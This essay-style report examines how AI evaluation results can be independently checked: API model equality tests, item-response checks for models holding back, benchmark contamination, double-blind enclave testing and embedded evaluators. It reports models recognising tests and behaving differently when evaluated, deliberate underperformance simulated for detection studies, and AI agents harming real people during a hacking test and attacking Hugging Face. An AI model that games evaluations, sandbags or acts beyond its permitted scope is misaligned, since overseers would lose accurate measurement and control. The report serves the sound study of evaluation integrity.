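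In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models in known ways, for example by lowering the precision of the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected when one model had been completely replaced by another, except between closely related models such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, where it succeeded about three times in four.

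They then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that were selling access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights at either of two standard precisions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI, one of the hosts, passed every test. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, and says that none of the hosts saw the results before publication. Together AI had said publicly that it used reduced precision, so either its audited endpoints did not use reduced precision or the test failed to detect it.

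A host can fail the test without distorting benchmark scores. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two sources explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores. The test works best as a warning before a rerun. If the API fails it, the rerunner should find another host or run the weights directly.

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can only compare it with old answers from the same API, if somebody collected them at the time. A tester who publishes a score could also publish ten answers to each of 25 fixed prompts at very little cost. Anyone rerunning the test could then check whether the API still behaves as it did on the day of the original test.

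In theory, a host could use cryptography to prove that a particular model produced each answer. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which proving a single output of a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes, which is far too slow for an evaluation with thousands of long answers.

### Comparing an API with its own past answers

Stored answers to ordinary benchmark questions can serve the same purpose. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from the UK's AISI, applies a method from educational testing to 192 AI models' answers to questions from eight safety tests. Examiners use this method, item response theory, to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

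The theory gives the probability that a model with ability θ passes a question as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Take a model with θ = 1 and two questions with a = 2, an easy one (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 2). The model should pass the easy question 88% of the time and the hard one 12% of the time. The chance that it passes only the easy one is about 78%, and the chance that it passes only the hard one is about 1.4%. Both outcomes give a score of one out of two, but the second should make an examiner suspicious.

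Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three checks on this basis. The person-fit check flags improbable patterns of that kind. The ability check estimates θ from 40 questions and compares it with an earlier estimate. The fingerprint check compares the answers one by one with stored answers from the claimed model and does not use the overall score.

| Check | What the tester needs | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
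|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A reference copy, or answers saved earlier | Substitution, fine-tuning, much lower precision | Small changes in precision |
| Person-fit | The published difficulty of each question | A model that holds back on some questions | A model that holds back on all of them |
| Ability | An earlier estimate of the model's ability | A general rise or fall, and most substitutions | A swap for a model of equal ability |
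| Fingerprint | Stored answers to the same questions | A swap for a model of equal ability, and drift | The reason for the change |

To test the first two checks, the researchers instructed models to be unusually cautious during an evaluation. When the models were cautious on only some questions, person-fit flagged at least 90% of the runs. When they were cautious throughout, person-fit flagged 35% of the runs and the ability check flagged 84%. Person-fit also wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, a rate the researchers had chosen in advance. For the fingerprint check, they collected new answers from 16 endpoints, which represented 14 distinct models, and correctly identified 13 of the 14.

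They also found an apparent case of drift. One endpoint's results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions. The expected rate was 2.0%, so the researchers concluded that the endpoint's behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same. That conclusion depends heavily on the 2.0% rate. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that a typical endpoint's results differed on 25% of TruthfulQA questions when they repeated the test, because the automatic grader often changes its verdict after small changes in wording. Compared with 25%, 33.6% is much less remarkable. Repeating the comparison on Do-Not-Answer, another of the eight tests, would be more convincing, because a typical endpoint's results differed between runs on only 2.8% of its questions.

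In July 2026, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues raised a more general doubt about the method in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They warned that data from AI benchmarks often look very different from the human test results for which statisticians designed the theory. A school exam may have thousands of students and fifty questions, whereas an AI benchmark may have thousands of questions and fewer than 200 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the effect when they fitted the standard model to two halves of their data. On one test, the questions that seemed most informative in one half kept only 28% of their apparent power in the other. An adjustment raised this to 68%. The fingerprint check is less exposed to the problem than the other checks because it compares answers directly.

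All these methods also assume that nobody is trying to defeat them. A dishonest host that recognised the published questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Even if the host is honest, a match shows only that the behaviour is the same as before, since two different sets of weights can give very similar answers.

### Running an old model years later

Rerunning Autopsy 4.16.0 in ten years will require a copy of the program and a virtual machine. For a closed AI model, the closest equivalent to a numbered release is a dated version, and the developer decides how long to offer it. In 2023, AI as Normal Technology criticized OpenAI for keeping these versions available for only a few months, because this made reproducible research very hard.

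At least one snapshot has lasted much longer. The models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached through OpenRouter for their August 2026 paper include gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the name of OpenAI's June 2023 snapshot. The name alone doesn't establish that the weights are the same, but an outsider could investigate, because Chen and colleagues published their 2023 prompts and the answers. When they ran their opinion poll twice on the June version, it gave different answers to 7.0% of the questions, while 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed between the March and June versions. If somebody asked the same questions today and about 7% of the answers differed from those of June 2023, that would be good evidence that the model is still the same.

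When a developer offers a dated version of a model, it promises not to change the weights. That promise does little to protect against faults in serving them, and it ends when the developer retires the model. After that, a rerun depends on whether the developer has kept the weights and is willing to run them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public. Storage is a small part of the cost of a rerun. GLM-5.3's weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running them also takes processors and someone who can still get the old software to work.

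Preserving the weights makes a later rerun possible but does not give anyone the right to one. Anthropic did not promise to keep every retired model available to customers, and a company that goes out of business may not keep its files. Outsiders can keep their own copies of an open-weight model, as they do with old versions of Autopsy, and need nobody's permission to use them.

A promise about released models may also not cover the version that matters, which is often the one outsiders tested before the release. The o3 preview shows how much a model can change between its published score and its release. A later check would require the developer to keep the exact version behind each published result, along with the serving software, hidden instructions and filters. The developer could publish a hash of the weights with the score, so that an auditor who gained access years later could confirm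 they had the right file. The hash would not help ordinary customers, who see only the model's answers.

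## Tests that publication would spoil or make dangerous

Even a developer that keeps every old model may have good reason not to publish the tests. An ADARE playbook can stay online for years because publishing it does not change how Windows behaves. But AI developers train their models on text and code from the web, so a later model may learn from a published test, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated model may get a question right because it has memorized the answer, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do on new problems of the same kind.

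Publishing a test does not spoil an exact rerun on the model that produced the original score. If a developer finishes training a model in May and a tester publishes the questions in June, the model cannot have learned them in training. Anyone who can still get that model can rerun the test years later, provided the model cannot look up the answers online. But publication may ruin the test for the next model, which is usually the one people want to know about. In forensics, by contrast, the same Recycle Bin playbook can be used to check last year's finding and to test next year's version of Windows.

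### How much has leaked

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs it had published in 2024. The bugs come from open-source projects, so their fixes were on the web before the test existed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code when given only a task's identification code.

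GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to screen for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model remembered, so the exercise shows that the test has leaked, but not how much.

OpenAI also complained about the grader. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set. In one case the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but that name does not appear in the description. A good programmer would probably fail that task, while a model that remembered the original repair could pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the release notes of the software it was repairing.

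*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more recent figures for four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved questions and one unsolved one, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then recited other questions from the same test. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

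| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score on 20 tests | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted score. That score is too low an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a question that it also remembers. On HumanEval, ERNIE drops from 100% to 3.66%, and it could surely solve more than that without relying on memory. But a model can also benefit from a question it has seen without being able to recite it, so a low count of recited questions does not prove that the model has seen few of them.

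Other methods give very different figures. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used text matching to check 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that 13.8% were contaminated. When they hid parts of the same questions and asked six frontier models to restore them, 72.5% of the questions produced signs of memorisation. In the other study, none of the four base models recited more than 6.9% of MMLU. The two studies tested different models, but a contamination figure clearly means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

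The effect on scores is also hard to measure. Reddy and Karmakar estimated that contamination added 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing from zero to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores improved sharply at around 100 copies, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The largest had 344 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as GLM-5.3, so the results don't provide a figure for frontier models. If the trend with size continues, however, frontier models would be more vulnerable to contamination.

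A developer can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions. To detect this, the MaxxBench benchmark makes small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks and updates the grader to match. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, which would explain part of the drops.

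### Tests that could help an attacker

Some tests would be dangerous to publish even if no model ever trained on them. To find out whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester needs questions about the difficult steps and an answer key. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists this kind of national-security content, along with contamination, among the reasons for hiding a test even from the model's developer.

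The parts of the package that a sceptic most needs are often the ones that would help an attacker, such as the answer key, a scaffold that gets a model to complete an attack, and transcripts of the successful runs. Publishing only the questions would be safer, but then nobody else could grade the answers. A hacking test may become safe to release once users have installed fixes for the software flaws it uses, but instructions for making a pathogen do not become safe in the same way.

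Forensic researchers avoid a similar problem by sharing simulated disks, since disks from real cases contain private and sometimes illegal material. This works because Windows writes the same kind of deletion record whatever the file contains. A harmless chemistry question is a poorer substitute for a dangerous one, because a model might be able to answer one and not the other.

Running the test can be dangerous too, as UK AISI found when its AI agents acted against real people during a hacking test. Anyone who downloaded the same test might run it on an ordinary internet connection with nobody watching.

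### Models that recognise the test

Some malicious software checks for signs of a virtual machine or an analyst's tools and does nothing harmful when it finds them. An analyst who ran such a program only in a virtual machine would record it as harmless, and so would anyone who repeated the experiment. An AI model that recognised a safety test might likewise behave better than it does with real users, and reruns would reproduce the good behaviour.

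The parallel is only partial. A programmer deliberately put the check into the malware, and an analyst can look for it in the code and disable it. A model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to, and nobody can tell whether it has by reading the weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows signs of recognising one benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which gives agents jobs to do on a command line and grades the results with tests that the agents cannot see. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), whose experiment *Benchleaking* repeated, found that the model stated rules from those hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

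In the repeat, K3.1 stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while working on them, and K3 did so on one. When the researchers asked the models to list their instructions, K3.1 stated such rules on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on 6. One task called for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and K3.1 listed the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed for each voice. But music textbooks also give such ranges, so a model could have guessed them, and the counts came from an AI judge. Schaeffer and Räuker got better evidence by editing tasks. When they changed a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 kept applying the old rule.

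These figures measure memory of one published ability test, not a general sense of being tested. A model with similar memory of a safety test could still identify the behavior the grader was looking for. Keeping the test private would prevent that, but a model could still detect something artificial in the scenario itself, such as a company whose files all date from the same afternoon.

### Ways to keep a test secret

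Testers have tried to protect their questions without asking the public to take everything on trust. Each arrangement lets outsiders check something different.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions with a public sample | The style of the questions, and how the grader and the model perform on the sample | The score on the private questions, or faults in them |
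| Fresh questions each round | Earlier rounds in full, if the tester releases them | The current score, or whether two rounds were equally hard |
| Sealed commitment | After release, whether the tester changed the questions, and the score if the model is still available | Anything before release, or whether someone leaked the questions |
| Test held by a trusted third party | The holder's published method and its record on other tests | The questions and the grading |

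A public sample can help reveal contamination. Suppose a tester randomly divides 500 questions, publishing 100 and keeping 400 private. A later model scores 85% on the public questions and 70% on the private ones. The 15-point gap is about 3.5 times its standard error of 4.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Outsiders can check the 85% themselves but have to trust the tester about the 70%.

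Outsiders also have to believe that the private questions are sound. Anyone can read the tests in SWE-bench Verified and dispute OpenAI's audit of them. If OpenAI had kept the set private, outsiders would have seen only that progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. They might have concluded that the models were reaching a limit.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret when the model is closed, because questions sent through the developer's API end up on the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why ARC Prize tested o3 on its "semi-private" puzzles and not on the set it holds back completely. Developers can promise not to store the questions, but testers cannot check whether they keep that promise.

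Testers can avoid reusing leaked questions by writing new ones for each round. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested three frontier models on newly generated problems, asking them to fill in hidden parts. The models succeeded much less often than on older benchmarks. But new questions make it harder to compare results between rounds. If one model scores 77% in spring and its successor scores 80% in autumn, the autumn questions may have been easier. The tester can check by giving the autumn questions to the spring model, as long as the developer still offers it.

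To make a sealed commitment, a tester publishes a hash of the questions, answer key and grading rules before the test, and releases the files later. Anyone can then recompute the hash, which will not match if even one character has changed, so the tester cannot quietly drop questions that gave an awkward result. The tester should include a long random number in the files so that nobody can guess a short question and confirm the guess. Publication does not harm a rerun on the old model, so the tester could release everything when it retires the test, and outsiders could then reproduce the score if they could still get the model. The method will not work for a weapons test that never becomes safe to release.

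If a third party holds the test permanently, both its competence and its interests matter. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) raises this concern about companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models. Bansal and Maini simulated an honest version of this arrangement by training one copy of a small model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When GPT-4o judged the two copies, it preferred the one trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that same copy 39.1% of the time. The judges were AI models standing in for a company's human staff, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it appeared even though no test questions leaked.

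A secret test does not stop a developer from entering many versions of a model and announcing only the best result. The introduction to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory that tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the top scorer. The holder of a private test could reveal this practice by reporting every version it had tested.

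### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google announced a pilot in which two outside bodies tested its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google their prompts or seeing the model's weights. The testers were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Both used PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined.

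The method depends on a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area that runs code on data the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key that no outside software can read. It also calculates a hash of the running software and signs it with a private key derived from its secrets, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip.

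Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any analysis code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. The only special power this brings is the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and compares the hash with the one it expects.
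4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides can exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its real code and files through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run. It can hide parts of its own code if the software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
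7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the results to whichever side they chose, or to both.

The sixth step addresses a problem that the hardware alone cannot solve. An attestation confirms which program is running, but that program could still copy the evaluator's prompts to the developer. The evaluator therefore has to know what the developer's code can do, even when the developer wants to hide how it works.

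For the pilot, Google loaded the weights into an enclave on its own cloud service, with a single Nvidia H100 processor. AVERI took prompts that no model had ever processed from the reserve of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. They covered subjects such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers, and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's institute then ran its own unreleased prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

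The technical report does not give the model's scores, the number of prompts or the cost. Its main result is that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into the same enclave. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AISI had tried an earlier version with no secrets in it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology data set. Trask and colleagues report that they used five rows of the data set.

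They cite a figure from Nvidia that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, but they did not measure this in the pilot. The main obstacle they report is the human work of legal agreements and code review. They hope that standard tools will eventually make an attestation as easy to check as the padlock in a web browser.

### What AVERI still had to trust

An enclave normally protects a customer from the company that owns the computers. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break that protection. In the pilot, however, Google was both the cloud company and the developer AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. The technical report acknowledges three ways in which this dual role weakened the protection.

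- Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash. The source code is open, but building it requires private signing keys. Google publishes the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process.
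- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. In the design that Trask and colleagues recommend, the signature comes from the chip's manufacturer and each participant verifies it independently.

The pilot therefore did not give AVERI mathematical certainty that Google could not see the prompts, though none of this suggests that Google looked at them. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with the manufacturer's signature, would remove part of the problem, but AVERI would still need to know what Google's code did. The pilot is easier to defend as an addition to trust than as a replacement for it. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present the technical safeguards as an addition to contracts and promises not to store prompts, which they say have long kept outside tests confidential.

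The attestation described in the technical report identifies the software in the enclave, but it does not by itself show that the weights were the ones behind the Gemini service that customers use. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer has an incentive to swap versions between an evaluation and a release, because the version that performs best in testing may not sell best. A published hash of the weights would rule this out only if the developer could also prove that the public service uses the same file. A simpler check would be to compare answers from the enclave with answers from the API, using prompts that don't need to be secret.

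### Proof of a run is not a rerun

If AVERI published a score with a perfect attestation, the public could confirm that certain software had run on a genuine chip. But the prompts would still be private, and so would the grading unless AVERI released the answers. The attestation would be valid even if the graders had marked safe refusals as failures. In the GSM8K exercise, government institutes found a faulty answer extractor only because they could read each other's code and transcripts.

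Neither of the pilot's two tests is a rerun of the other, because AVERI and Singapore's institute used different prompts. To rerun AVERI's test, a second evaluator would have to load the same prompts and weights into a new enclave, then grade the answers independently. The method seems well suited to this, since AVERI could share its prompts with one more trusted body and still hide them from Google. That would test reproducibility, but only evaluators whom AVERI and Google both agreed to admit could do it.

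The model's size is another limit. OpenMined and Google both call Flash-Lite "frontier class", but it is a small model from the Gemini 2.5 generation that fitted on one processor, and Google already had Gemini 3 models by February 2026. Trask and colleagues accept that the largest models, some with trillions of parameters, will need many processors with encrypted connections between them, and they name this as their next step.

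Other researchers are looking for evidence that depends less on chip manufacturers. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety, lists zero-knowledge proofs among the meeting's subjects. These are mathematical proofs that a computation was correct, and they do not reveal its inputs. They could remove the need to trust the hardware, but someone would still have to read the questions and decide whether the test is any good.

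## Who does the rerun and what they may publish

The sixth condition is the freedom to run a test and report the result. An examiner can compare versions of Autopsy and publish the result without anyone's permission, even if ADARE's moderators reject the experiment. A second evaluator of Gemini would need permission from both AVERI and Google. Open-weight models meet the condition. For example, CAISI did not need Z.ai's consent to publish a disappointing coding score for GLM-5.2. The developer of a closed model decides which evaluators get more than ordinary customer access, so it can also set terms for what those evaluators publish.

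Oracle and some other database companies have long imposed similar terms, through licences that forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Criminal trials are a more useful comparison, because one side holds the evidence and the law requires it to share that evidence with the other.

### The defence's right to examine the evidence

Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure is the main provision in US federal courts. If the defence asks, prosecutors must let it inspect and copy data and objects in the government's possession that matter to the defence, belong to the defendant or will form part of the prosecution's case. They must also hand over the results of relevant scientific tests and, since December 2022, a complete statement of each expert's opinions and the reasons for them. A defence expert with a copy of the disk can run any program on it, including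 the one the police used, and prosecutors have no say in what the expert concludes.

Some evidence is too harmful to copy. Under a 2006 federal law, images of child sexual abuse stay with the government or the court, and the defence examines them at a government facility. An AI developer that keeps its weights but lets outsiders work on its premises offers something similar. In a criminal case, however, a judge can rule whether the defence had a fair opportunity to examine the material.

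The right is of little use to a defendant who cannot pay an expert. Such a defendant may ask the judge for funds without telling the prosecution why. The statute's basic limit is $2,400 per expert, and it rises with federal pay. Before an expert can be paid more, the trial judge must certify that the work is unusual in character or length, and the chief judge of the circuit must approve the extra payment. Checking one Recycle Bin record might cost less than the limit, but reviewing 170,000 lines of DNA software would cost more. The defendant also has to find an independent expert, which Chin and colleagues say is difficult.

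The defence reruns that reach court are also a biased sample. In general, the defence has to disclose its own test results only if it plans to use them at trial. If its expert confirms the police finding that someone deleted a file at 14:02, the lawyer can keep quiet. Courts therefore hear mostly about re-examinations that disagree with the police, which makes it hard to learn from trials how reliable the original work usually is.

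### Offers to let evaluators inside

Nobody outside an AI company has a general right like the defence's. But in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise came after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

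On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It lists five conditions that more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations thought such an arrangement needed: independent evaluators who keep full editorial control, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and access, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors.

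Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The six-week pilot, due to begin in early December, is a review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models.

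| Subject | What the forum's letter asks for | What Transluce has agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff who assess comparable risks | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts, with OpenAI deciding on any further request |
| Final say over the report | The evaluator | Transluce, subject to redactions |
| Redactions | Time-limited, and only for critical interests such as security and privacy | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
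| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, though OpenAI covers the computing |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | A board safety committee gets the full report and will hear complaints |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It also agreed to publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If that model turned out to deceive its overseers, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the board committee, but the public would not learn about it from Transluce's report. Transluce will at least publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

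Critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

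A short pilot with narrow access can still find a great deal. To check a published score, an evaluator needs the model, the test and the settings more than staff messages. The messages matter more if the evaluator suspects that the company ran the test forty times and published the best result.

### Control over what evaluators publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies were concerned that an evaluator who had worked inside one of them might carry its trade secrets to a rival.

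The companies and evaluators discussed having staff watch the outsiders at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. The second measure would protect secrets but make comparisons harder, because a team that had learned how Anthropic runs a sabotage test could not run the same test inside OpenAI until its first job had ended.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Firms new to the work must submit their reports for its approval until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It usually removes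 confidential material, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large.

These accounts are compatible, since the sources described negotiating positions and the companies described their practice. Anthropic's exception for new firms is still large, because a new firm is more likely to bring an unfamiliar method and is least able to turn down a contract.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic says that part of what evaluators see could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing and training. But one person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information a company regards as its most important property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

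Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI tries to handle the overlap. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so.

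Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe these limits an essential part of the agreement. Describing them helps readers decide how much weight to give a report. But even an honest report could be impossible for anyone else to check, because the details a company is most likely to remove, such as the exact version of the model, the training data and the amount of computing, are often those a second evaluator would need to repeat the work.

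### How independent the evaluators are

A defence expert works for the opposing side, but most AI evaluators belong to a small field whose members move between evaluation groups and AI companies, and some hope to be invited back. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. Being able to rerun the tests would help both people who think evaluators are too friendly to the industry and people who think they exaggerate its dangers.

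The forum's main answer to conflicts of interest is AEF-1, a 19-page standard that lists minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot. The most detailed criticism comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, whom people involved in the forum had pointed to the standard in response to an earlier post of his. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

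Bak-Coleman's clearest example concerns employment. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, or has an offer to start next month, can answer no. The journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator in a recent METR assessment of Anthropic had been discussing a job with Anthropic, while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. He links to the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told its readers about the talks. But the standard's question did not require it to, and a less scrupulous evaluator could have left them out.

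Another gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI has now chosen Goodfire as an assessor. If Anthropic still has its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He prefers the approach of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a rival manufacturer join a discussion but not vote on recommendations that those ties affect.

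Goodfire also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's assessment, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It is a poor example of outside checking, though it may be a very useful service.

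These loopholes look easy to close with a 48-month rule and a question about job offers. The problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access is harder to solve. An evaluator who wants to come back next year has a reason to be gentle this year, even if nobody on the team owns shares in the company or has ever worked there. Disclosure does not remove that reason, because every evaluator who depends on an invitation has it.

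A rerun by someone else would reduce the damage from an evaluator's conflict of interest. A sympathetic evaluator can choose easy questions or describe an alarming result mildly, and no conflict-of-interest form will reveal it. The first team's sympathies matter much less if a second team can run the same questions and read the same transcripts. Conflicts matter most when nobody can repeat the work, which is the case for most embedded work.

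### Testing, reviewing and rerunning

People use "third-party evaluation" for at least three activities, and they answer different questions.

| Activity | Example from 2026 | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the company's test | CAISI's repeat of Z.ai's GPQA-Diamond score | A wrong score or a missing setting | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Running a new test | METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release | Abilities and faults that the company's tests missed | Whether the company's own score was right |
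| Reviewing the company's records | METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | Weak reasoning, or claims without evidence | Whether the model would behave the same way again |

METR's recent posts include both new tests and reviews of company reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, describes the evidence behind its review of a report that Anthropic issued in February. METR had a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every place where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see.

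A reviewer who has the company's report but not the transcripts can still catch a bad argument. If the company reports that a model solved 12% of a set of research tasks, the reviewer can ask how many tasks there were and whether the token limit was too low. But the reviewer can't check the 12% figure itself, just as a forensic examiner can't check the findings in a police report without a copy of the disk.

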